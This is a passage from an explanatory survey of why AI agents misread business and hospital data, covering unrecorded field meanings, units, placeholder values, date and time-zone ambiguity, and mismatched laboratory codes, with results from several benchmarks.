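The meanings of customer-defined columns, by contrast, are often not written down even inside the company, so a better model would have no more documentation to use. Bodensohn and colleagues also found that some customers use standard SAP fields for purposes other than the documented ones. An agent that relies on the official meaning of such a field would be right at some companies and confidently wrong at others.

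Sometimes an agent can recover an unwritten rule from other data. Tomitsuka and colleagues at the data-analysis company TextQL simulated a food-delivery business with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. One task asked whether each discount offer had paid for itself, separately for members and non-members. Members whose card is declined lose their benefits after seven days, but their contract stays on file until somebody cancels it weeks later. The contract's dates can therefore be mistaken for the dates of membership. Of the runs that failed, 24 used the contract's dates, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars.

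Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced the right table, each at its highest reasoning setting. They reconstructed membership from the billing history and checked it against orders that had received a member's discount. GPT-6.1 Sol first used the contract dates, then started over when it found 1,057 orders supposedly from members that had received no benefit.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall result, solving 34.8% of the 210 tasks. Many failures had causes other than misreading data, such as poor forecasts, so this score does not measure how often models misread it. The simulation also has no outdated tables that contradict the current ones. The consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues left such tables out because including them would have made the correct answer depend on undocumented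 conventions.

*RUBICON* (2026) reports accuracy of around 10% on BEAVER, a benchmark based on an untidy private company data warehouse, compared with more than 80% on public benchmarks. Telling the model which tables to use and how to join them raises accuracy on BEAVER to just over 30%. Choosing and joining the right tables is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but most queries fail even with that help.

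### Fields that are filled in but not authoritative

A field can have a clear name and a valid value but not hold the correct answer, because the organisation keeps that answer elsewhere. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a fictional financial-technology company, whose sales records, support tickets, recorded calls and documents the agents could read. The researchers ran six models in each of two agent programs and gave each of the 12 combinations three attempts at each of eight questions, for a total of 36 attempts per question.

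One question asked what service credit a customer was "actually owed" on its contract. A service credit is a discount for poor service, and the contract record's field for it held 0. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20, so the maximum applied. The benchmark's answer is 15%, and 10 of the 36 attempts gave both that figure and the correct dates, which the question also asked for.

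Even this answer is open to dispute, because the salesperson admits on the call that the credit is not yet in the contract. A finance department could reasonably insist that the company owes nothing until someone with authority amends the contract. The word "actually" in the question is also a clue that the obvious field is wrong, and a real request might not include that clue.

In a less debatable case, two sales systems, Salesforce and HubSpot, recorded different amounts for the same deal. A property on the HubSpot record identified Salesforce as the system of record, meaning its value counts when the two disagree. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in all six attempts, while the other five models were correct once in 30 attempts combined. Most agents either did not find the property or did not use it.

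When no property identified the right record, almost every attempt failed. One question asked which engineer had the most open items on the product roadmap. There were two roadmap projects, one of which was no longer being updated, and none of the 36 attempts was correct. Another question asked which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Only one offer was still valid on the day of signing, and one of 36 attempts found it. The agents built on the two strongest models made fewer tool calls on these questions than on the other six, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that these agents found a plausible value and stopped looking.

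The same models did far better when a question or a company document stated every rule they needed. When they could run code, the four strongest answered between 22 and 25 of 27 such questions correctly. On the eight questions with hidden facts, also with code, they got 15, 12, 6 and 2 of 24 attempts right. A new employee might learn within weeks which sales system to trust or when the roadmap moved, but the researchers did not test how people would do on these eight questions with only the records.

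## Units, placeholder values and dates

An agent can pick the right field from the right table and still misread the value in it. A field named "glucose" may be in mg/dL or mmol/L. A taxi fare of -1 may mean that nobody recorded the fare, and 03/04/2026 may mean March 4 or April 3. These values look self-explanatory, so an agent has less reason to look for documentation than it does with a column called "A2".

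### Units and scales

Converting glucose from mmol/L to mg/dL means multiplying by about 18, because a mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams. A millimole therefore weighs about 180 milligrams, and 180 milligrams per litre is 18 per decilitre. Every substance has its own factor. *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* (Samadian, McManus and Wilkinson, 2014) uses 38.67 for HDL cholesterol and 88.57 for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. An agent that applied the glucose factor to an HDL value of 1.7 mmol/L would report 31 mg/dL, which is worryingly low, instead of the correct 66.

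Samadian and colleagues worked with the records of 536 heart patients that a hospital in Nebraska had collected between 1986 and 1989. The table did not give any units. These are two of its rows:

| | Height | Weight | Systolic blood pressure | Cholesterol | HDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1.82 | 177 | 128 | 227 | 55 |
| Patient 2 | 179 | 196 | 13.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The first patient's height is in metres and the second's is in centimetres. Their blood pressures are in millimetres and centimetres of mercury, and their cholesterol values are in mg/dL and mmol/L, respectively. Both weights seem to be in pounds. An agent that averaged the two HDL values without converting them would get 28, but the correct average is 60 mg/dL. Real patients can have either level, so the wrong result would look plausible.

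Sometimes another column shows which unit a value is in. If patient 1's weight of 177 is in kilograms, their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 53, which is extreme obesity. If it is in pounds, the index is 24, which is normal. The table grades patient 1's body mass index risk as "low", so the weight must be in pounds. Patient 2's grade is "high", which fits either unit, because their index would be 28 if the weight is in pounds and 61 if it is in kilograms, both above normal.

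Patient 2's blood pressure of 13.4 is even harder to interpret. It equals 134 millimetres of mercury, the usual unit, if it was recorded in centimetres of mercury, or about 100 if it was recorded in kilopascals, the unit Samadian and colleagues used to define high blood pressure. Both readings are ordinary and fit the low-risk grade, so a program that only rejects impossible values would accept either.

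Converting units is easy by comparison. Once every value had a unit, the researchers' software converted the readings and found all 134 patients whose blood pressure an expert had graded as high, with no false alarms.

A unit mistake is easier to notice when the two units differ by a large factor. Computers often store a time as a count from the start of 1970. The count 1767225600 is midnight on 1 January 2026 if it is in seconds, and 21 January 1970 if it is in milliseconds. An agent working on recent orders should notice that a date in 1970 is wrong. Pounds and kilograms differ by a factor of only 2.2, so the same number can be a plausible body weight in either unit.

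Mistaking a ratio for a percentage changes a value by a factor of 100, but the error isn't always obvious. A "rate" of 0.5 could mean 50% or 0.5%. If the field holds the share of customers who renewed, a value of 15 in another row shows that the column uses percentages, because a share written as a ratio can't exceed 1. In a sales growth field, 15 could mean either 15% or 1,500%, since a small company's sales can grow that much.

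Numbers typed by hand are often off by a factor of ten. Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, studied the routine hospital records of 80 women in Romania. Some of the glucose entries were in mmol/L multiplied by ten. An entry of 45 meant 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL, which is normal. An agent that assumed the entry was in mg/dL would report dangerously low blood sugar.

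The researchers multiplied entries that fitted this pattern by 1.8. That works well for 45, because a woman with a fasting glucose of 45 mg/dL would probably be ill. It would work badly for 80, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether it is a normal reading in mg/dL or a mmol/L reading multiplied by ten. In the second case it equals 144 mg/dL, and a fasting level of 126 or more indicates diabetes.

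Singer and colleagues flagged each value they had converted and repeated their main analyses without those records. They multiplied implausibly low potassium values by ten, assuming a misplaced decimal point, and discarded any that were still implausible. They treated their results for the hormone prolactin as exploratory because many records lacked both a unit and the laboratory's normal range. An agent could similarly report a number with the unit it assumed, or leave the number out.

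### Placeholder values

A placeholder value is an entry such as -1, 0 or 9999 that stands for "unknown". In the acne records, a laboratory result of 0 meant that no result was available, and the researchers treated every such entry as missing. An agent that took the zeros literally would have counted every woman whose HDL cholesterol was recorded as 0 as having low HDL, which the study defines as under 50 mg/dL. This would have distorted the answer to the study's main question, which was whether thyroid problems go together with low HDL.

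No living patient has an HDL of 0, so a simple check would catch that error. The check is less reliable for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which can fall almost to zero in people with a severely overactive thyroid. A laboratory that rounds its results could report such a level as 0.0. If a database also used 0 for missing results, an agent would need a second field, such as the patient's thyroid hormone level, to tell the two apart.

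A zero can also be a real value. In New York's taxi data, a toll of 0.0 means the passenger paid no toll. An agent that learned to discard zeros in one column and then did the same in the toll column would throw away most of the rides.

Sometimes a whole row is a placeholder. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that most hospital databases contain invented patients that staff use to test new software versions. Some also contain admissions for a bed or a piece of equipment, created so that staff could send samples to the laboratory. An agent that counts admissions will count these too, and each row may look fine on its own. Albu and colleagues recommend using a list of known identifiers to remove test patients when the hospital extracts the data, because they are difficult to detect afterwards.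 An agent that receives the data later usually doesn't have that list.

### How well models notice damaged data

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models notice placeholders and other defects in tables. Twelve data scientists chose 27 public tables on subjects such as health, sport and transport, and cleaned them. The researchers built 53 question-answering tasks on these tables, then wrote 260 small programs that each damage a table in one of five ways:

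- **Missing data:** an empty cell, such as a taxi ride with no distance.
- **Bad values:** placeholders and obvious errors, such as -1, 9999, "TEST" or the spreadsheet error "#REF!".
- **Outliers:** values too extreme to believe, such as a resting heart rate of 220 or a $10,000 fare for a short ride.
- **Inconsistent formatting:** the same value in different forms, such as "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22".
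- **Inconsistent logic:** values that contradict each other, such as a ride that ends before it starts.

Each program alters at least one cell and at most a tenth of the rows, and only in ways that make the obvious calculation wrong or impossible. It also produces a repaired table, which the researchers use to compute the correct answer. Across the different table sizes, there are 2,980 table-question pairs.

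In the researchers' illustration, an agent has to find the average fare per mile. Suppose three rides of 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles have fares of $18.50, $25.00 and -$1.00. An agent that treats -$1.00 as a real fare gets an average of $2.13 per mile, and one that leaves out the third ride gets $3.27, but neither answer looks like an error.

The main comparison used 313 pairs with tables of ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. The prompt described all five defects, gave -1 and 9999 as examples, and told the model to repair what it could and discard the rest. Models answered either by reasoning alone or by writing and running Python code. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with Python.

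| Model | Clean | Formatting | Outliers | Bad values | Missing data | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | 75.5 | 79.2 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 88.7 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 35.8 | 41.5 | 35.7 |
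| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 54.7 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 14.3 |

GPT-4.1 answered 98.1% of the questions correctly on clean tables and 41.5% when the tables contained bad values. The best models were still wrong on 45% of the tables with bad values, even though the prompt had warned them about such values. Inconsistent logic was the hardest defect for most models, probably because the agent has to compare several columns or rows to find it. The 59% drop for o4-mini in the paper's introduction applies only to inconsistent logic. Averaged over all five defects, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 62%.

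The models did much worse without Python, even on clean tables:

| Model, without Python | Clean | Formatting | Outliers | Bad values | Missing data | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.0 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 50.9 | 42.9 |
| o3-mini | 73.6 | 66.0 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 19.6 |
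| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 39.6 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 16.1 |

The other four models got at most 17.0% right on clean tables. In a separate test with tables of different sizes, accuracy without code fell almost to zero at 16,000 tokens, while accuracy with code stayed fairly stable. Python therefore solves much of the problem of calculating over long tables.

Python helps models less with noticing what is wrong with the data. It raised o4-mini's score by 17 points on clean tables but lowered it slightly on tables with bad values. Gu and colleagues observed that code let models apply a standard routine, such as deleting every row with an empty cell, without examining the actual problem. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, but a row with a missing body mass index should stay if the index can be calculated from height and weight. With Python, o4-mini answered 67.6% of questions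 correctly when the right repair was to delete rows and 44.8% when it had to work out or replace a value. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

RADAR always provides evidence for the right repair, so most failures on damaged tables count as ignored evidence. The evidence in real tables is often less clear. A fare of -1 could be a one-dollar refund, and a heart rate of 220 in a vaguely named column could be an athlete's peak. The researchers excluded questions with several reasonable repairs and gave each table only one kind of defect. The prompt's warning about what might be wrong also makes the test easier than normal use, where agents get no such warning.

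*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) later tested five newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the same 313 pairs. An agent with Python got five extra calls to inspect the table for damaged rows, then one response to decide how to handle them. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so part of the problem was that agents didn't look. But Qwen Plus, GLM-4.5-Air and MiniMax-M2.5 still gave some wrong answers after finding every important damaged row. The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may notice more without extra calls.

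### Day, month and year

Suppose an agent asks for a patient's laboratory results and receives three dates: 03/04/2026, 07/04/2026 and 25/04/2026. There is no 25th month, so the last date must put the day first. If one system wrote all three, the other two are 3 April and 7 April. Without the third date, they could also be 4 March and 4 July. For a patient in hospital, tests four days apart may be more likely than tests four months apart, but that is only a guess.

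A numeric date shows whether the day or the month comes first only if the day is above 12. In a normal year, 144 of the 365 dates have a day of 12 or lower, so if dates are spread evenly over the year, a sample of three fails to show the order about 6% of the time, and a sample of five about 1%. Real dates often cluster, though. A table of rents due on the first of each month never shows the order, however many rows it has, and neither does a list of appointments for the first week of April.

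Other fields can help show whether the day or the month comes first. The taxi table in RADAR has a day-of-the-week column, which contains "Saturday" for a ride dated 04/10/2021. 10 April 2021 was a Saturday and 4 October was a Monday, so the month comes first. (This wouldn't work for 05/09, because 9 May and 5 September always fall on the same weekday.) The current date can also rule out a reading. If today is 10 March 2026, a sample with the collection date 03/04/2026 must be from 4 March.

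The inference from 25/04 fails if the rows come from different systems. A company that merges its British and American sales records may have both date orders in one column, just as the Nebraska table had two units in one column. In that case, 25/04 shows the date order only for rows from the same source. An agent should check for a column that names the source before applying one date order to the whole table. If the tool returned only one record, the agent can request more.

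Two-digit years add a third possible order. *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of Korean and English models, prints a model's answer to a request to convert four dates to one format:

| Date given | Model's reading | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12/31/2021 | 31 December 2021 | None |
| 31-12-21 | 31 December 2021 | 21 December 2031 |
| 01/02/2022 | 2 January 2022 | 1 February 2022, if the order is not consistent |
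| 02-01-22 | 2 January 2022 | 22 January 2002, if the year comes first |

The first date shows that the slashed dates put the month first. The second shows that the dashed dates do not, but 31 could be a day or a year. The model chose the more natural reading and added that the years were uncertain. Its reading is probably right, because it makes the list two dates, each written in both formats. Two-digit years can also leave the century unclear. A patient born on 03/04/26 may be a newborn or a hundred years old.

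### Date formats and tokens

A separate problem is whether a model can read a date at all when only one reading is possible. The boundaries between a model's tokens often don't match the parts of a date. In 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606, Llama 3 splits the digits into 102, 716 and 06. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, examined whether such splits cause errors. They wrote 6,500 test items in 21 date formats, with three kinds of task:

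- In 1,500 items, the model decides whether two differently written dates are the same day. Ten models scored between 88% and 97%.
- In 2,000 items, it adds or subtracts time from a date. Scores ranged from 24% to 65%.
- In 3,000 items, it uses a date to answer a question about a passage of text. Scores ranged from 9% to 53%.

On the passage questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2% with dates like 14/03/2025 and 61.2% with dates like 14032025. Across models and formats, accuracy fell moderately as the splits in the dates got worse (a correlation of -0.42, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The models also differed greatly in size, so the splits explain only part of the fall. Agent designers can easily avoid this problem by having tools return dates with separators.

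These scores can't show how often models confuse day and month, because the researchers accept every valid reading. One item asks what date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and both 18 November 1997 (counting from 5 April) and 17 December 1997 (counting from 4 May) count as correct. This scoring is fair for an ambiguous date, but in a real task only one answer would be right.

In some cases, the language of a question matters more than its date format. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each in four date formats, making 15,000 in total. The questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. GPT-4o averaged 62.7% over the five languages, with 71.3% in Arabic, 54.3% in English and 51.7% in Hausa. Most of the smaller models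 did far worse in Hausa than in English.

For date arithmetic, the correlation between bad token splits and accuracy was -0.97 in Hausa and -0.89 in Arabic, but only -0.17 in English. The researchers think models have seen enough English dates in training to reassemble the pieces. However, the study included only two languages with little training data and did not test the effect of changing the splits, so the cause remains uncertain. For English-language tools, token splits seem to be a minor cause of misread dates.

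### Time zones and midnight

An order with the timestamp 2026-03-31T23:30:00Z can fall in March or April, depending on the time zone. The Z means the time is in UTC, and in Bucharest it was already 2:30 in the morning on 1 April. A Romanian shop would count the order in April, but an agent that keeps only the date from the timestamp would count it in March.

The effect of a time zone error depends on the length of the period being totaled. If orders arrive evenly around the clock and the agent's time zone is off by five hours, about 21% of orders (5 out of 24 hours) land on the wrong day, but only about 0.7% land in the wrong month. A monthly total would be nearly right, but every row in a table of daily totals could be wrong and still look right.

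Midnight can also be a placeholder. Some systems store a birthday as 1990-04-03T00:00:00Z because the field requires a time and nobody recorded one. If an agent converts this to New York time, as it needed to do for the order, the result is the evening of 2 April, so it gets the patient's date of birth wrong.

Daylight saving time makes some local times ambiguous. When clocks in New York go back on 1 November 2026, 1:30 a.m. happens twice, an hour apart, so a timestamp of 1:30 that night could mean either one unless the record also gives the difference from UTC. In spring, clocks skip an hour, so one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) presents a benchmark for such cases. Its questions also involve the international date line, weekends, and places like Kathmandu, which is five hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC.

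On 500 realistic questions written by GPT-5 Pro and checked by three people, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%, while a fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, only repeated its prompt. Instructions about the answer's format often made answers better formatted but did not reliably make them more accurate. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, they raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. After training on 60,011 examples, four open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on questions of the same type. The three with usable results on the realistic questions scored between 36.6% and 45.2% on those.

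Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, tested whether models can connect a place with its time zone. They gave eight open models a date and time in one of 289 cities. The best, Llama 3 70B, was almost always right about the time in the same city some hours later. It was right 56.1% of the time when asked for the current time in another city, and 33.4% when asked for the time in another city some hours later (the paper's introduction gives 25.4%). Putting the correct time zones into the prompt helped, mostly for cities whose zones the models could already name when asked directly, so the models had failed to use information they could recall.

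In both tests, the models worked without tools. An agent that can run code should leave the arithmetic to a time-zone library, which contains the rules for each place and year. If a timestamp has no zone, such as "2026-03-31 23:30", the library can't supply it, and the agent has to find out whether the system records UTC, head office time or the customer's local time.

### Relative dates

On 5 December, "last month" could mean November or the 30 days up to that date. The difference matters when an agent turns the phrase into a database filter, because either version will return results that look reasonable.

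*Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often models get phrases like "this spring" wrong. Llama 3.1 405B failed a check on its dates in 22% of answers. In 17% of answers, it failed because it didn't follow instructions, for example by listing every day in a range when the prompt asked for the first and last. In 3%, it clearly misinterpreted the phrase or miscalculated, for example by taking "last season" to mean the same season a year earlier. In the remaining 2%, its answer was as reasonable as the reference answer. For example, "this spring" could start on 1 March or at the equinox on 20 March.

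By this measure, true misreadings of relative dates were uncommon even for a model from 2024. The study looked only at phrases in people's questions, but tool outputs can contain relative dates too. A field called "sales_last_month" in a report from 30 November refers to October. If the agent opens a saved copy on 5 December, it will probably assume November. To find the mistake, it needs to know when the system created the report.

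### Which event a date records

A nurse takes a blood sample on 31 March, the laboratory reports the result on 1 April and a clerk enters it into another system on 3 April. All three dates are correct, and the record may have a field for each or only one field called "date". An agent needs the first date to count the tests done in March, and the second to work out what a doctor knew at a given time.

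Sorting by reporting time can also put results in the wrong order. Suppose the laboratory takes seven hours to report a blood sample taken at 8:00 and one hour to report a sample taken at 11:00. The older sample, reported at 15:00, then appears to be the latest. If the patient received insulin at 9:00, the agent would present a blood sugar from before the treatment as the current one.

The same confusion can spoil prediction models built from hospital records. Albu and colleagues warn researchers about "temporal leaks", in which a model receives information from the future. If the table gives only collection times, the 8:00 result seems to be available at 8:00, although nobody on the ward sees it until 15:00. The model would then look better in testing than it could be on the ward.

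*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Jwa et al., 2026) measured how easily models confuse two kinds of date. The researchers gave each model two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with a revision timestamp (when an editor saved it) and a collection date (when someone downloaded it). Downloading an old version today doesn't make its contents any newer. Some web-scraping tools that agents use return collection dates like these.

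One example question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025. The older version gives the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer version gives the Boston Bruins. The researchers gave one version the collection date 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the two dates and changed nothing else. The correct answer is the Bruins both times.

Across 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older version of a page had the date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and the models mostly gave the outdated answer. The prompt explained what a collection date was, so the models clearly ignored evidence they had. In a test on 128 other pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were explicitly told not to choose by collection date.

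The strongest models barely had this problem. On the same 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On invented facts that no model could have memorised, both scored 100% at their high reasoning setting, whichever version had the matching date. At the low setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, but nearly all of its responses still included the correct answer, some alongside the outdated one. Reasoning before answering didn't always prevent large losses in smaller models. It reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons first, lost 51.8.

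Oh and colleagues chose the dates to be as likely as possible to mislead agents. When both collection dates were months after the question date, swapping them lowered scores by at most 6.2 points, so the larger drops don't show how often agents make this mistake in normal use. Each date in the test also had a name and a definition, which a laboratory record with a single field called "date" would lack.

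## Codes, and mapping errors documented in health care

A wrong code is rarely obvious from the data, whereas a wrong unit or date sometimes produces a result that is impossible or doesn't fit the other values. In the standard that laboratories use to identify tests, 2160-0 means creatinine in serum or plasma (the liquid part of blood) and 1751-7 means albumin. The digits don't indicate either substance, so 1751-7 on a creatinine result looks as plausible as the right code.

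Names can mislead too, but they narrow down the possible meanings. The name "CURRENT_BAL_AMT" at least indicates that the column holds some kind of balance. An agent that sees only 1751-7 has to recall the meaning from training or look it up. Looking it up doesn't help if the code is wrong, because the agent gets the correct definition of the wrong code.

People overlook wrong codes as well. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) describes software that uses a result's unit to correct its code. One of the paper's tables lists 26515-7, the code for platelets, next to glucose. The text gives 1920-8 as another code for glucose, but it is the code for AST, a liver enzyme. Both errors were published in a journal, though they may be misprints that don't affect the software.

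The last digit of these codes is a check digit calculated from the others, which catches most typing errors. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) gives 82190-8 as the code for a herpes test. The check digit for 82190 should be 0, so a program could reject that code. It could not reject 26515-7 or 1920-8, because both are valid codes for something.

### The main kinds of code

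The laboratory standard is LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). The Regenstrief Institute, a US non-profit organisation, has maintained it since 1994, and *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that more than 165 countries use it. It has over 104,000 codes, because each one combines six attributes of a test. The codes in this table come from the tests that Cholan and colleagues studied:

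| Attribute | What it fixes | Codes that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyte | The substance | 2160-0 creatinine; 1751-7 albumin |
| Property | The kind of quantity | 3094-0 urea nitrogen by mass; 14937-7 urea nitrogen in moles |
| Timing | One moment or a period | 17862-4 calcium in one urine sample; 18488-7 calcium in urine collected over 24 hours |
| Specimen | What the laboratory tested | 2339-0 glucose in blood; 2350-7 glucose in urine |
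| Scale | A number or a category | 16935-9 amount of hepatitis B antibody; 5193-8 whether the antibody is present |
| Method | How the laboratory tested it | 2842-3 prolactin by any method; 20568-2 prolactin by immunoassay |

Some pairs differ in more than one attribute. The two hepatitis B codes, for example, also differ in method.

SNOMED CT is a list of clinical concepts such as diagnoses, symptoms, organisms and types of specimen. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (Luu, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes a test's LOINC code as a question and the SNOMED CT code as its answer, when that answer is not a number. For example, a LOINC code can identify a test for coronavirus in a nasal swab, and a SNOMED CT code can record the result as "detected".

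Users can also combine SNOMED CT codes to express something that has no code of its own. In *Digitalization of the Mandatory Notifications System for Infectious Diseases in Germany*, Suwono, Rode and colleagues (2026) had to express "mucosal bleeding" by joining 131148009 (bleeding) to 414781009 (mucous membrane) with a third code meaning "finding site". Another organisation might combine codes differently for the same symptom, and a search for one version would miss the other.

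RxNorm, the US standard for drug identifiers, has separate codes for ingredients, tablets of a certain strength, brands, and combinations of ingredients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, gives every medication its own number. A VA manual, quoted in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), calls this a "meaningless number". The number deliberately contains no information about the drug, so it can stay the same when the drug's name or classification changes.

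Finally, most hospitals have local codes, which are identifiers used only inside that organisation, such as the "GLU" in the glucose record. Before two hospitals can combine their data, someone has to write a mapping, a table or rule that translates one set of codes into another.

### How a local test gets a standard code

The mechanical part of mapping is simple. *lab*, a package for the programming language R, includes a sample table from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. One row has the local code 50931, the label "Glucose", the fluid "Blood", the category "Chemistry" and the LOINC code 2345-7. For each laboratory result, the package looks up the local code in the table and adds the LOINC code from the same row. If the code isn't in the table, the package writes "NA".

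The program doesn't examine the result itself, so one wrong row puts the wrong code on every result of that test. Because those results all have the same code, none of them stands out.

Writing the row is the hard part. The label gives the analyte, but the fluid may not identify the specimen precisely. The row uses 2345-7, the code for glucose in serum or plasma, although 2339-0, for glucose in blood, looks like the better match. The mapping is probably right, because chemistry analysers normally test serum or plasma, but the person writing the row needed to know that. The choice of code matters a little because glucose is about 11% higher in plasma than in whole blood. The row also doesn't show whether the laboratory reports glucose in mass or molar units.

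Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson point out that the missing attributes may be spread across the unit, the sample type, the device and the name of the panel the test belongs to. They cite earlier work in which 6% to 19% of laboratory tests could not get a LOINC code because information was incomplete or wrong. *Mapping Hungarian procedure codes to SNOMED CT* describes mappers choosing a broader concept when the standard has no equivalent, which loses detail that nobody can recover from the standard code.

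More information disappears after the mapping. Luu and colleagues created a fictional patient at two US hospitals, one in Nebraska and one in Dallas, and gave the patient nine laboratory tests at each. They then followed the data:

1. In Nebraska, the analyser sent its result to the laboratory's own software using a local dictionary instead of a standard one.
2. The laboratory software in both hospitals showed the method. In Nebraska it did not show the specimen.
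3. The patient's electronic record showed the specimen but not the method, so a doctor could not see how the laboratory had done the test.
4. When the result reached the other hospital, a summary of the visit still included the specimen and had an empty space for the method. The table of laboratory results, where doctors compare values over time, included neither.

The researchers compared the codes for six of the tests, and three of the six pairs did not match. Nebraska used a withdrawn code for HbA1c, a diabetes test, and a code for whole blood on a clotting test done on plasma. Dallas used the code for an ordinary troponin test, although its test was the high-sensitivity kind. (Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.)

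Matching codes did not make the results comparable either. These are two of the tests, with results that laboratories using each hospital's equipment had reported for samples of the same material:

| | Nebraska | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| D-dimer, code | 48065-7 | 48065-7 |
| D-dimer, result | 279 ng/mL | 0.368 mcg/mL |
| D-dimer, normal range | Under 500 | Up to 0.50 |
| Troponin, code | 89579-7 | 10839-9 |
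| Troponin, result | 14 pg/mL | 44.1 pg/mL |
| Troponin, normal range | Under 21 | Up to 45 |

D-dimer is a sign of blood clots. An agent that collected both D-dimer results by their code and ignored the units would report a fall from 279 to 0.368. In the same unit as the first result, the second is 368, about a third higher.

The troponin results have the same unit, but 44.1 is normal in Dallas and more than twice the Nebraska limit. A doctor in Nebraska who judged the Dallas result by the Nebraska range could suspect a heart attack in a healthy patient. Correcting the Dallas code would make this mistake easier, because the two results would then share a code. The difference comes from the manufacturer's equipment, which LOINC doesn't identify. An agent should therefore compare each result with the range that came with it, even when the codes match.

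### How often laboratories choose different codes

Manufacturers of test equipment publish catalogues that recommend a LOINC code for each test. Cholan and colleagues asked five US medical centres for the codes they actually used and compared them with the catalogues of three manufacturers. Of 331 tests that appeared in both, 136 (41%) had a different code. The share varied widely between the centres:

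| Medical centre | Tests compared | Different code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 108 | 54% |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| 4 | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 57 | 14 | 25% |

Centre 1 supplied most of the tests and most of the mismatches. It didn't say which model of instrument it used, so the researchers could compare its codes only with the manufacturer's catalogue in general. Without Centre 1, the share of mismatches falls to 28 of 132, or 21%. However, the researchers had picked centres with unusually good information technology, so ordinary laboratories may do worse.

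A mismatch is not always an error. For prolactin, centre 1 used the code that names no method, while the manufacturer recommended the one for immunoassay. Both codes fit the test, but the laboratory's is less specific. For calcium in urine, the centre used the code for a 24-hour collection. Only the laboratory knows how long the patient collected urine, so its code may well be better than the manufacturer's.

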